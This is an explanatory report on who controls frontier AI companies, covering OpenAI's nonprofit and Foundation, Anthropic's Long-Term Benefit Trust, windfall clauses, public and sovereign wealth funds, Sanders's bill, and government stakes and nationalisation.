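In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its stated purpose. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. If a nonprofit's directors neglect its mission, the people it is supposed to help usually cannot sue, but a state attorney general can act for them. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, whose attorney general represents its beneficiaries. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes those beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

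Donations could not pay for the computing OpenAI wanted, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. For example, if a $10 million investment came to be worth $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. The cap mattered only if OpenAI became extremely profitable, and even then it affected only who received the money and gave nobody a way to stop a harmful product.

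The cap was also an agreement between OpenAI and its investors, which they could change together. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to raise the cap by 20 per cent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times an investment would rise to about 620 times after ten years. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares, which have no cap on returns.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

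On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft and the other investors had no vote. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

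The board had the legal authority it needed, but it could not run the company without its staff, and it never gave the public a convincing explanation. The episode is less useful as a test of whether a board could stop a dangerous model, because a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board blamed a breakdown of trust and did not find that concerns about product safety had caused it. Employees might have supported Altman less firmly if the dispute had been about a specific danger, although they would still have had the same shares to sell.

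### What a public benefit corporation changes

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, gives the company's purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation's directors to balance its public purpose against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects, but it does not specify how much weight each should have.

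Only stockholders, the people who gain most when a company puts profit first, can sue over that balance. In a listed company, those suing must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. A person harmed by one of the company's models could not use this claim, though they might have others.

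In practice, the status allows directors to protect the public but doesn't require it. Directors have a good defense if shareholders object to delaying a profitable model, but they probably have one for releasing it too. American courts already give directors of ordinary companies a lot of discretion, so this permission adds only a little.

Stockholders can also vote to give up the status. CNBC reported in August 2025 that Elon Musk's xAI, founded in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, had given up that status by May 2024. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its mission.

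### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI originally planned to end the nonprofit's control over its business. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's lawyers replied in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions". Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, were already reviewing the plan, and OpenAI agreed under pressure from them to keep the nonprofit in charge.

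The restructuring went ahead in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion. Regardless of the size of its stake, the foundation has the sole right to appoint the company's directors, through a special class of stock called Class N, and it can also remove them.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to get the foundation's written approval before it changes its mission, sells material assets or, in most cases, issues other shares that vote on directors. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This rule is much stricter than the balancing that Delaware requires of other benefit corporations.

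The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

The main weakness is that the two boards can have almost the same members. The conditions require only two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board, so the rest can sit on both and supervise their own decisions. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 board did try to impose its judgement, but the outcome does little to refute him.

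The foundation's board can also give up its Class N shares and the control that comes with them. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction in its rights. The attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense, but the memorandum gives him no explicit veto, so he might have to persuade a San Francisco court to stop the change.

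OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the attorney general's consent, but it can ask for different terms. The company plans to list on the stock market in 2027. A critic of its structure told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard to list at a good price, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask for new terms.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, wanted a court to undo the restructuring. His lawyer, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), said the attorneys general could not "sanitize" unlawful conduct with a hasty deal. Musk also sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

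In May 2026 a nine-person jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. He had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and he filed in 2024. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it at once and dismissed all his claims. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal.

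OpenAI's lawyer called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk did own a rival developer, which points to a general problem with relying on private lawsuits for enforcement. Few people can afford to fight a company of OpenAI's size over its charitable purpose, and those who can may have a commercial reason to do it, unlike an attorney general, who has no competing product.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

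Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and chose a different structure. Anthropic has always been a for-profit company, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects some of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and with no financial interest in the company. They hold a single Class T share, which pays nothing.

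Anthropic chose the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. They recently chose Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, thinks the Trust still looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

The Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that the Trust nominates one of the four, the seventh director, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. Without that consent, the Trust can choose only three of the seven directors. The founders are likely to control the committee. Anthropic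 has used an exemption in Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on it, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

Three directors depend on the Trust alone, three depend on a shareholder vote that the founders control, and the seventh needs the approval of both sides. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves. If they wanted to replace him, they would need four directors to agree. If the shareholders' three directors supported him, the seventh would decide. That director might be the most independent person on the board, because neither side could remove the seventh director alone.

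A vacancy on the board can matter as much as these rules. According to the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the Trust's seats was empty by early October. That left three directors appointed by the Trust and three others, and under the rules at the time the chief executive broke ties.

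The seven founders hold their voting majority through a single Class F share. Each has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and the majority decides. Four founders can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined. The share will lapse once most of the founders have left. The Trust will then have much more influence, and the board will divide into three groups that serve three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower.

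#### Who can change or enforce the Trust

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. A paper that Fortune described in June 2026 preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's, but noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust. Before the listing, loops found nothing in Anthropic's charter that let shareholders override the Trust, and concluded that any such rule must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

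According to thezvi's reading of the listing documents, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive special voting shares, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. These employees may care about more than their own wealth, though their chosen charities also gain when the share price rises.

It is unclear who would defend the Trust if the company ignored it. The lawyers John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman wrote in a 2023 description that the company could enforce the trust agreement, as could groups of stockholders with large enough, long-held stakes. No attorney general has the role that Jennings and Bonta had at OpenAI, because Anthropic is not a charity. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that the full agreement might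 give the Trust no real power. The trustees' appointments since then make this less likely, but nobody outside the company can rule it out until Anthropic publishes the agreement.

### Who could stop a profitable but harmful decision

The table applies the question to each structure. It includes the attorneys general because they are the only people in it whom voters chose.

| Structure | Who could stop the decision | Who chose them | Who could weaken the check |
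|---|---|---|---|
| Profit cap | Nobody | No one | OpenAI and its investors |
| Public benefit corporation | The directors | Usually the stockholders | The stockholders |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its board or safety committee | The foundation's earlier directors | The foundation's board, after notice to California |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees, by changing directors | Anthropic at first, then the trustees | The founders and employees together |
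| Attorneys general | A court, at their request | Voters in Delaware and California | A later attorney general |

If OpenAI wanted to release a model that could help someone attack a power grid, Kolter's committee could halt the release without having to weigh the lost revenue. At Anthropic, the full board could refuse to release such a model, but the trustees could not block it themselves. If the directors wanted to go ahead, the trustees would have to replace some of them, which might come too late. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, though it is part of the company.

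OpenAI's structure protects the public better against dangerous models than against market power, while antitrust law does roughly the opposite. One example of a harmful commercial decision is OpenAI's plan to stop selling its models to Cursor after a competitor bought Cursor. The safety committee probably has no authority over who may buy a model. The foundation could replace the company's directors, but that is an extreme response to a dispute with one customer. The foundation must approve major sales of the company's assets, but the California memorandum does not require its approval when the company buys a competitor.

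Trustees choose their own successors, and foundation directors do much the same. This lets them resist investors, whose votes they do not need, but it also means the public cannot remove them. Even if they are wise and public-spirited, a handful of people still decide for everyone, which is the arrangement Whittaker objects to.

### Speed, money and the power to amend

The best defence of these structures is that they already exist. A company can set up a safety committee in weeks and use it immediately, while California's first attempt at a law for frontier developers ended in a veto. A mission lock also lets managers spend money on safety without fearing a shareholder revolt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a warning to investors that Anthropic's decisions "may conflict with" their financial interests. Because of the founders' votes, investors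 who dislike this have little choice but to sell.

When Anthropic listed, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make its systems safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company has some money to help it keep this promise. Its cash and short-term investments, plus the proceeds of the listing and the private share sale, totaled roughly $237 billion. The Tech Portal reports that $69.8 billion of its purchases and leases fall due within 12 months. Anthropic could pay those bills for a year or more with very little revenue, which few companies of its size could do.

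But its total commitments are nearly four times that sum, and it can meet them only if revenue keeps growing quickly. Suppliers can also apply pressure without holding voting shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, so Anthropic could lose both sales and investment during a long pause. The founders also have a personal stake in the share price. Each has about 243 million shares, worth some $20 billion at the offer price, although they have promised to give away most of their wealth.

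The political scientist Sarah Kreps, quoted by HeadTopics, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic gave up little by delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI has had more to give up, and its record is poor. As it needed more capital, it loosened its profit cap, then abolished it, and tried to remove the nonprofit's control. Two elected officials, rather than OpenAI's own leaders, prevented that last change, and they could do so only because OpenAI had started as a charity.

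Anthropic could give its Trust similar protection by publishing the trust agreement and requiring a public official's consent to any change that would weaken it. But officials have local interests. Bonta's agreement, for example, includes safety conditions but also commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in California, which helps the state's tax revenue but has no obvious benefit for people elsewhere.

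## Profit pledges versus public shareholdings

Trustees and foundations may influence what an AI company does, but most of the money it makes still goes to shareholders. Other proposals would spread the money more widely. A company can promise to give away part of its future profits, or a public fund can own some of its shares.

### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away a rising share of its profits if they become very large relative to the world economy. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), written at Oxford University's Centre for the Governance of AI, worked out the idea in detail to prepare for an unlikely future in which AI does most human work and a few companies collect the income. The developer would sign a contract with a body that would distribute the money and could sue if the developer did not pay.

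The table shows their sample schedule. The dollar amounts are based on world output of about $113 trillion, the figure implied by 80,000 Hours' comparison with Walmart's revenue.

| Annual profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Share of that slice the company gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $113 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $113 billion to $1.13 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.13 trillion to $11.3 trillion | 20% |
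| Above 10% | Above $11.3 trillion | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. A company with an annual profit of $1 trillion would owe

($1,000 billion − $113 billion) × 1% ≈ $8.9 billion

or about 0.9 per cent of its profit. A better estimate of world output would barely change this, since the company would owe $9.0 billion if output were $100 trillion and $8.7 billion if it were $130 trillion. With a profit of $2 trillion, it would owe about $184 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the 20 per cent bracket. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06 per cent of world output, so even Apple would have owed nothing.

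A company can also be powerful without being profitable enough to owe anything under the schedule. The four giant AI companies that Goldstein and Salib imagine in 2045 have such thin margins that each would make only about $100 billion in profit and owe nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues mention a version based on market value, which is harder to hide than profit, but a company might then owe money in a year when it made a loss.

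### Why a company might sign, and whether it would pay

Signing early costs little for a company that will probably never earn enough to owe anything. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in an earlier paper also called *The Windfall Clause*, imagine a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, in which case it would owe about $488 billion annually. They valued the pledge at about $650 million in 2019, roughly 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. At the 10 per cent discount rate they state, the figure should be nearer $1.1 billion, which is still small compared with a frontier developer's costs.

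Signing early also makes the promise easier to defend in court. Directors of a Delaware company must act in its interests, but judges assess a decision by what the directors could have expected when they made it. Shareholders would have strong grounds to object to a sudden gift of $184 billion, but a company may reasonably accept a remote chance of having to make that gift in exchange for goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were a sensible payment then and later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax.

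The goodwill might come from customers, from employees, and from governments that would otherwise tax or seize the company. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid wages 38 per cent lower than companies with a poor one. AI developers may save much less, judging by the salaries Anthropic advertises.

A windfall clause might also make developers more careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race and finds that a clause adopted before a leader emerges can in theory produce complete safety and improve every company's prospects. Sharing the prize makes losing less painful, so teams have less reason to cut testing short. But under the sample schedule, a company with a trillion-dollar profit would keep more than 99 per cent of it. A clause would probably have to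 take much more, and at lower profits, to change anyone's behaviour.

The contract could also fail just when the money came due. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, by a law student, explains that English judges might find a future windfall too speculative to justify damages. They would also refuse to enforce the promise directly if the company had received nothing in return for it. If a developer owed $184 billion and saw only a 30 per cent chance that a court would make it pay, breaking the promise would cost it about $55 billion on average, plus legal fees, and would damage its reputation. It could also sell its technology to a buyer that had never signed the contract.

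A promise of shares may be easier to enforce, because English courts are more willing to order delivery of something unique. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest such a clause, under which the company issues new shares to a nonprofit once the company's profits or market value pass a set level. They also mention a cap on investors' returns, like the one OpenAI later abolished.

A government could tax large profits instead, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better overall. They defend their clause because it needs only a company's consent, and because the money could go to countries that have no AI companies to tax. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats the clause as a middle way, and notes a concern that taxes might not be enough if a few developers earned monopoly profits. The clause does not prevent a later tax, and could reduce a company's payments if the combined burden became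 too heavy.

### The voluntary offers of 2026

By 2026, the leading developers were discussing public shareholdings. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund on 6 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents the idea as a starting point for discussion. The Decoder pointed out that the proposal does not explain where the fund's money would come from. Futurism objected that the fund would make people's welfare depend on the technology industry's booms and busts. Investing in other businesses as well would reduce that risk.

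OpenAI was already discussing a more specific offer. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI* reports that in 2025 Sam Altman first suggested a gift of shares to the administration. In July 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving up 5 per cent of the company, a stake worth $42.6 billion at its valuation of $852 billion at the time. The stake would go into a fund to which the other leading American developers would each also contribute 5 per cent, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* adds that the talks were still "conceptual" and that the plan might need an act of Congress.

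Anthropic announced its own fund on 18 October. The fund would receive 5 per cent of the company's shares, worth about $100 billion at Anthropic's listing price. Shareholders would first have to approve this, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Commits 5% Stake To New Public Benefit Fund* (2026). The board could add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rose by 50 per cent above a baseline it had not yet disclosed. If each rise is measured from the last, a company that grew tenfold would pass five such steps, and the fund could reach 15 per cent. The money might go to nonprofits, to particular groups of people or to workers whose jobs AI affects. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that the fund and pledges by founders and employees would together bring the shares promised for the public good to about 20 per cent.

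However, the fund would be a company wholly owned by Anthropic. Elon Musk recommended "giving the shares directly to the public", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Musk owns a competitor, but he identified the fund's main limitation. Anthropic ruled out using the fund for lobbying or political donations and promised to explain its governance later. Unless the governance rules give outsiders some authority, Anthropic will still decide who benefits and when.

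### Sanders's plan for half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants the public to have a much larger stake and a vote. On 18 June 2026, he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. In a speech quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*, he said he wanted to tax not profits but something "far more valuable than that: the stock".

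The bill would make each large AI company issue enough new shares to give the fund 50 per cent. A company with 100 million shares would create another 100 million, so someone who had owned 10 per cent would be left with 5 per cent. Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the company would also have to give the fund one new share for every share it issued later, including those it gave employees, so that the fund kept its half.

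The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI, including receipts from data centres, computing hardware, advanced robotics, and models whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations. The bill would therefore reach Nvidia and the cloud companies as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. A public model like Apertus would be too small to count. A company whose receipts rose from $199 million to $201 million would go from owing nothing to owing half its shares, so a small company just below the threshold would have a strong reason to stop growing.

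Companies would also have 90 days to separate their AI businesses from everything else. Alphabet could not keep both Gemini and YouTube. But chips, data centres and models all count as AI businesses, so Google's processors, AI data centres and Gemini could stay together. Sitaraman and Narechania recommend a very different structural separation, which would split cloud computing from models.

#### Who would vote the shares

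An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party, and none could own shares in an AI company the tax covers. The commission would appoint directors to each company's board, and these directors could put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and the company's solvency ahead of its shareholders' financial interests.

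With half of the votes, the commission could block a proposal that needed a majority, but could not pass one if all the other shareholders opposed it. The fund would also receive half of each class of shares. On a plain reading, this includes the special shares through which Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation elect directors, so neither body could use those powers without the commission's agreement.

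Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but the bill makes that difficult. It bars the commission from using its votes in ways that coordinate competing companies' conduct. Voting for the same pause at OpenAI and Anthropic might break this rule, while a pause at only one would send customers to the other.

The commission's independence is also uncertain. The bill lets a president dismiss members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the Supreme Court has allowed presidents to dismiss FTC commissioners at will. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The incoming Democratic majority might be more receptive, but Congress would still need to override Trump's veto.

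### What the public would receive

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that a 5 per cent annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people. His office does not break down the $7 trillion, which assumes that AI companies would keep their current value after the bill passed.

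The bill does not guarantee the dividend. It authorises spending equal to 5 per cent of the fund's value, less running costs, but Congress would still have to approve the money and could use it for health care or housing instead. The bill also bars any payment that would require the fund to sell shares, so the cash would have to come from company dividends. Companies worth $14 trillion would have to pay out $700 billion a year, half to the fund and half to other shareholders. Developers that need their cash for data centres are unlikely to pay out that much soon.

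At the same 5 per cent payout, OpenAI's proposed stake would provide $2.13 billion a year, or about $6 a person. Adding 5 per cent of Anthropic at its listing value would raise the amount per person to about $21. The total would be useful for research or retraining, but $21 a year would make no visible difference to someone who had lost a job to AI.

#### Lessons from Alaska and Norway

Sanders cites Alaska and Norway as precedents. Alaska has put part of its oil income into a permanent fund for 50 years and pays residents a dividend. The payment was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the findings in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The fund holds more than $89 billion, according to a summary of the bill. Five per cent of that would be about $6,000 for each of Alaska's roughly 740,000 people, but state politicians now spend most of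 what they draw from the fund on public services. Congress could easily do the same with Sanders's dividend.

Norway's much larger fund, worth around $2 trillion, sends no cheques to citizens. The government spends a small part of the fund's value each year through its ordinary budget. The fund invests only abroad and generally holds no more than 10 per cent of a company's voting shares. Norway regulates its oil industry separately, and a government ministry, not the fund, holds the state's majority stake in the oil company Equinor.

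Alaska's and Norway's funds invest oil money in thousands of companies, which protects the public if oil becomes less valuable. Sanders's fund would own only AI companies. If their shares lost half their value, a 5 per cent dividend would fall from about $1,030 to $515. Sanders's office says that the companies would bear such losses, not the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who had come to rely on the dividend would still lose income. The fund in OpenAI's April proposal would be more like Alaska's and Norway's in that it would also invest outside AI.

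The designs also differ in who has control.

| Design | Who decides how to use the money | When money arrives | If AI companies lose value | Does control move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | A distributor chosen under the contract | After profits pass about $113 billion a year | Payments shrink or stop | No |
| OpenAI's 5% proposal | Not settled | When the fund receives dividends or sells shares | The fund shrinks | Not settled |
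| Anthropic's benefit fund | Anthropic, on present plans | When Anthropic chooses | The fund shrinks | No |
| Sanders's bill | Congress | When companies pay dividends and Congress approves spending | The fund shrinks | Yes, the commission gets half the votes |

A windfall clause could pay out billions of dollars without giving the public any say over a dangerous model, whereas Sanders's commission could vote on such a model even before the fund received any money.

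### Objections to public shareholdings

Shareholders would call Sanders's bill expropriation, because it would halve every existing stake, including those of employees and pension savers, without payment. *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, also objects that the bill would create a new regulatory regime for the industry. (The headline's monthly figure does not match the annual dividend that Sanders's office describes.) If the bill were challenged in court, judges would have to decide whether it imposed a tax or took property, for which the Constitution requires compensation.

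Sanders replies that AI companies built their models, usually without permission or payment, from books, songs, computer code and conversations that the public created. This is a reasonable argument for some public claim on the developers' wealth. It is much weaker for makers of chips or robots, which the bill would tax at the same rate, and it does not justify a public share of 50 per cent rather than 10.

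When a company offers its own shares, the government avoids the charge of expropriation, but the company may have its own motives for the offer. Outlook Business reports that the Trump administration had recently delayed the global release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and that a government order had temporarily suspended access to Anthropic's most advanced models. If a company offers shares while it is waiting for permission to sell its product, the offer can look like payment for that permission.

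Sanders's tax would also discourage investment. Suppose a company worth $100 billion raises another $10 billion by selling shares, so that the new investors own about 9 per cent. Normally, every existing owner's stake would shrink by about 9 per cent. Under the bill, the fund would keep its half, so the existing private owners' combined share would fall from 50 to 41 per cent of the company, and each owner's stake would shrink by about 18 per cent. People who want slower AI development might welcome less investment, but the tax would be hardest on newer companies, which depend on investors more than Google does, and could leave the industry more concentrated.

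A government that owns AI shares may also become reluctant to regulate AI, a concern Abdullahi (2026) raises in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. If a safety rule lowered the companies' value by 1 per cent, Sanders's fund would lose $70 billion, while a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would lose $426 million. The government already has a similar conflict because it taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent. But voters do not receive that tax as a cheque, whereas they would notice if a pause in AI development reduced their dividend.

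The bill provides some protection by making public safety one of the commission's goals and requiring it to publish its votes at least quarterly. A fund that spread its investments across the economy, as Norway's does, would have a smaller conflict because a rule for AI companies would affect only part of its value. It would also have less influence over each company.

The Decoder also mentions the worry that a government with a stake in OpenAI would be more likely to rescue it from bad investments. Sanders's bill bars the fund from bailing out AI companies, but Congress could still bail them out with other money.

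## Government control of AI companies, from golden shares to nationalisation

A public fund that owns shares in an AI company has a claim on the company's money. Governments can also control a company's decisions, sometimes without owning shares. They can threaten to buy from a competitor, veto a plan, order the company to supply something, or take over the whole business.

### What each form of control allows

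A government has the weakest formal powers over an AI company when it is only a customer. It can bargain over the terms of use and switch suppliers if it dislikes them. As a minority shareholder it may be able to vote, but with 10 per cent of the shares it can lose every vote. A golden share is a special share that lets it veto certain company decisions without owning most of the company.

Emergency powers let a government give orders to a company it does not own. In the United States, the main law is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. In a state-led project, the government would set the research goals and security rules, and the companies might continue as contractors. Nationalisation transfers a company to state ownership and control.

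| Form of control | What the government can decide or block | American example |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and procurement | What it buys, from whom and on what terms | The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic |
| Minority stake | Whatever its votes can sway, which may be nothing | 9.9% of Intel |
| Golden share | A fixed list of company decisions, by veto | U.S. Steel |
| Emergency powers | What a company must supply, and to whom first | Threatened against Anthropic in 2026 |
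| State-led project | Research goals, security and access to models | None in AI |
| Nationalisation | Anything the owners and managers could decide | None in AI |

The order is rough, because a large customer can have more influence than a small shareholder. Governments also hold several of these powers at once, along with the power to tax, license and investigate.

### The government's shareholdings

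The Trump administration has been buying stakes in private companies at a pace unprecedented in the US. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group. In October 2026, Mint counted 43 deals, including warrants (rights to buy shares later), and put the spending at about $30 billion.

The best-known holding is in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government received 433.3 million shares, almost a tenth of the company, for $8.9 billion. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*, Washington had already awarded Intel this money but had not yet paid it. Days before the deal, Trump had called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive.

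Trend's *USA neuvažujú o podiele v Nvidii, zamerať sa chcú na kľúčové odvetvia* reported that Intel described the government's ownership as passive, with no board seat or other governance rights. The government's shares were worth about $41 billion in October 2026, after reaching $61 billion. Taxpayers have a large gain on paper but no formal say over what Intel makes.

The U.S. government has no large claim on U.S. Steel's profits, but since 2025 it has held a golden share that lets it veto some of the company's decisions. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government veto the sale of the company or the release of a new model, if the share's terms included those decisions.

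Congress authorised the 2008 rescue, which supported hundreds of banks and other financial institutions, but it did not approve the recent deals, according to Cato's Tad DeHaven. Analysts told Mint that the legal authority for many of the deals' custom-made structures is untested. Nobody manages the government's holdings as a single portfolio. Democrats in Congress have already asked for documents about several of the deals, and DeHaven expects them to investigate further once they take control in January 2027.

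### Talk of stakes in Nvidia and the AI developers

In August 2025 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Nvidia did not need financial support, so the government was not considering a stake (Quartz, *Scott Bessent rules out a U.S. stake in Nvidia after Intel deal*). But in November 2026 Trump said he had thought about a stake and that it was "probably not too late" (Mint, *‘Maybe I should do it’*, 2026). By December he had raised the idea privately, though not with the company. One practical difficulty is that Nvidia has no comparable grants for the government to convert into shares (The Business Times, *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*).

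A stake would give the government a financial interest in several of its own regulatory decisions. The Justice Department is considering whether to challenge Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, and other officials decide which chips Nvidia may sell to China. Trump's own Nvidia shares are worth tens of millions of dollars, although the White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently.

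The administration already has influence at Nvidia without owning any of it. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November over a personal relationship that raised security concerns. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump contacted it and senior officials assured it that Huang's return posed no risk to national security.

Officials had discussed taking stakes in AI developers several months earlier. Reuters describes preliminary talks in spring 2026 about companies, including OpenAI, voluntarily giving up shares. Trump said the idea "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, disagreed. Ma (2026) reports that Sacks also warned against nationalisation, in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*.

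Some executives think nationalisation is a real possibility. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the leading developers, according to Fortune (2026). But Sam Altman said in March that it did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory", as Futurism reported.

### The cases for going further

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the security case for government control in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to automate AI research within a few years and then to give whoever controlled it a decisive military advantage. He argued that private companies could not protect such a system from Chinese spies and that their chief executives should not command it. He therefore predicted that the American government would be leading its development by about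 2027 or 2028, perhaps through arrangements like those it has with defence contractors.

His premise about security has held up fairly well, since Anthropic says that no developer can meet the strictest standards without the government's help. But the government could help several competing companies. A single project would also have too few outsiders able to check it, a weakness that Forethought identified.

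In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that the government should take over the two companies if they collapse. They think the companies could fail because AI models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors that are only slightly worse. The government would divide each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, supervised by Congress. The data centres would become utilities, with local or regional owners and strict price regulation.

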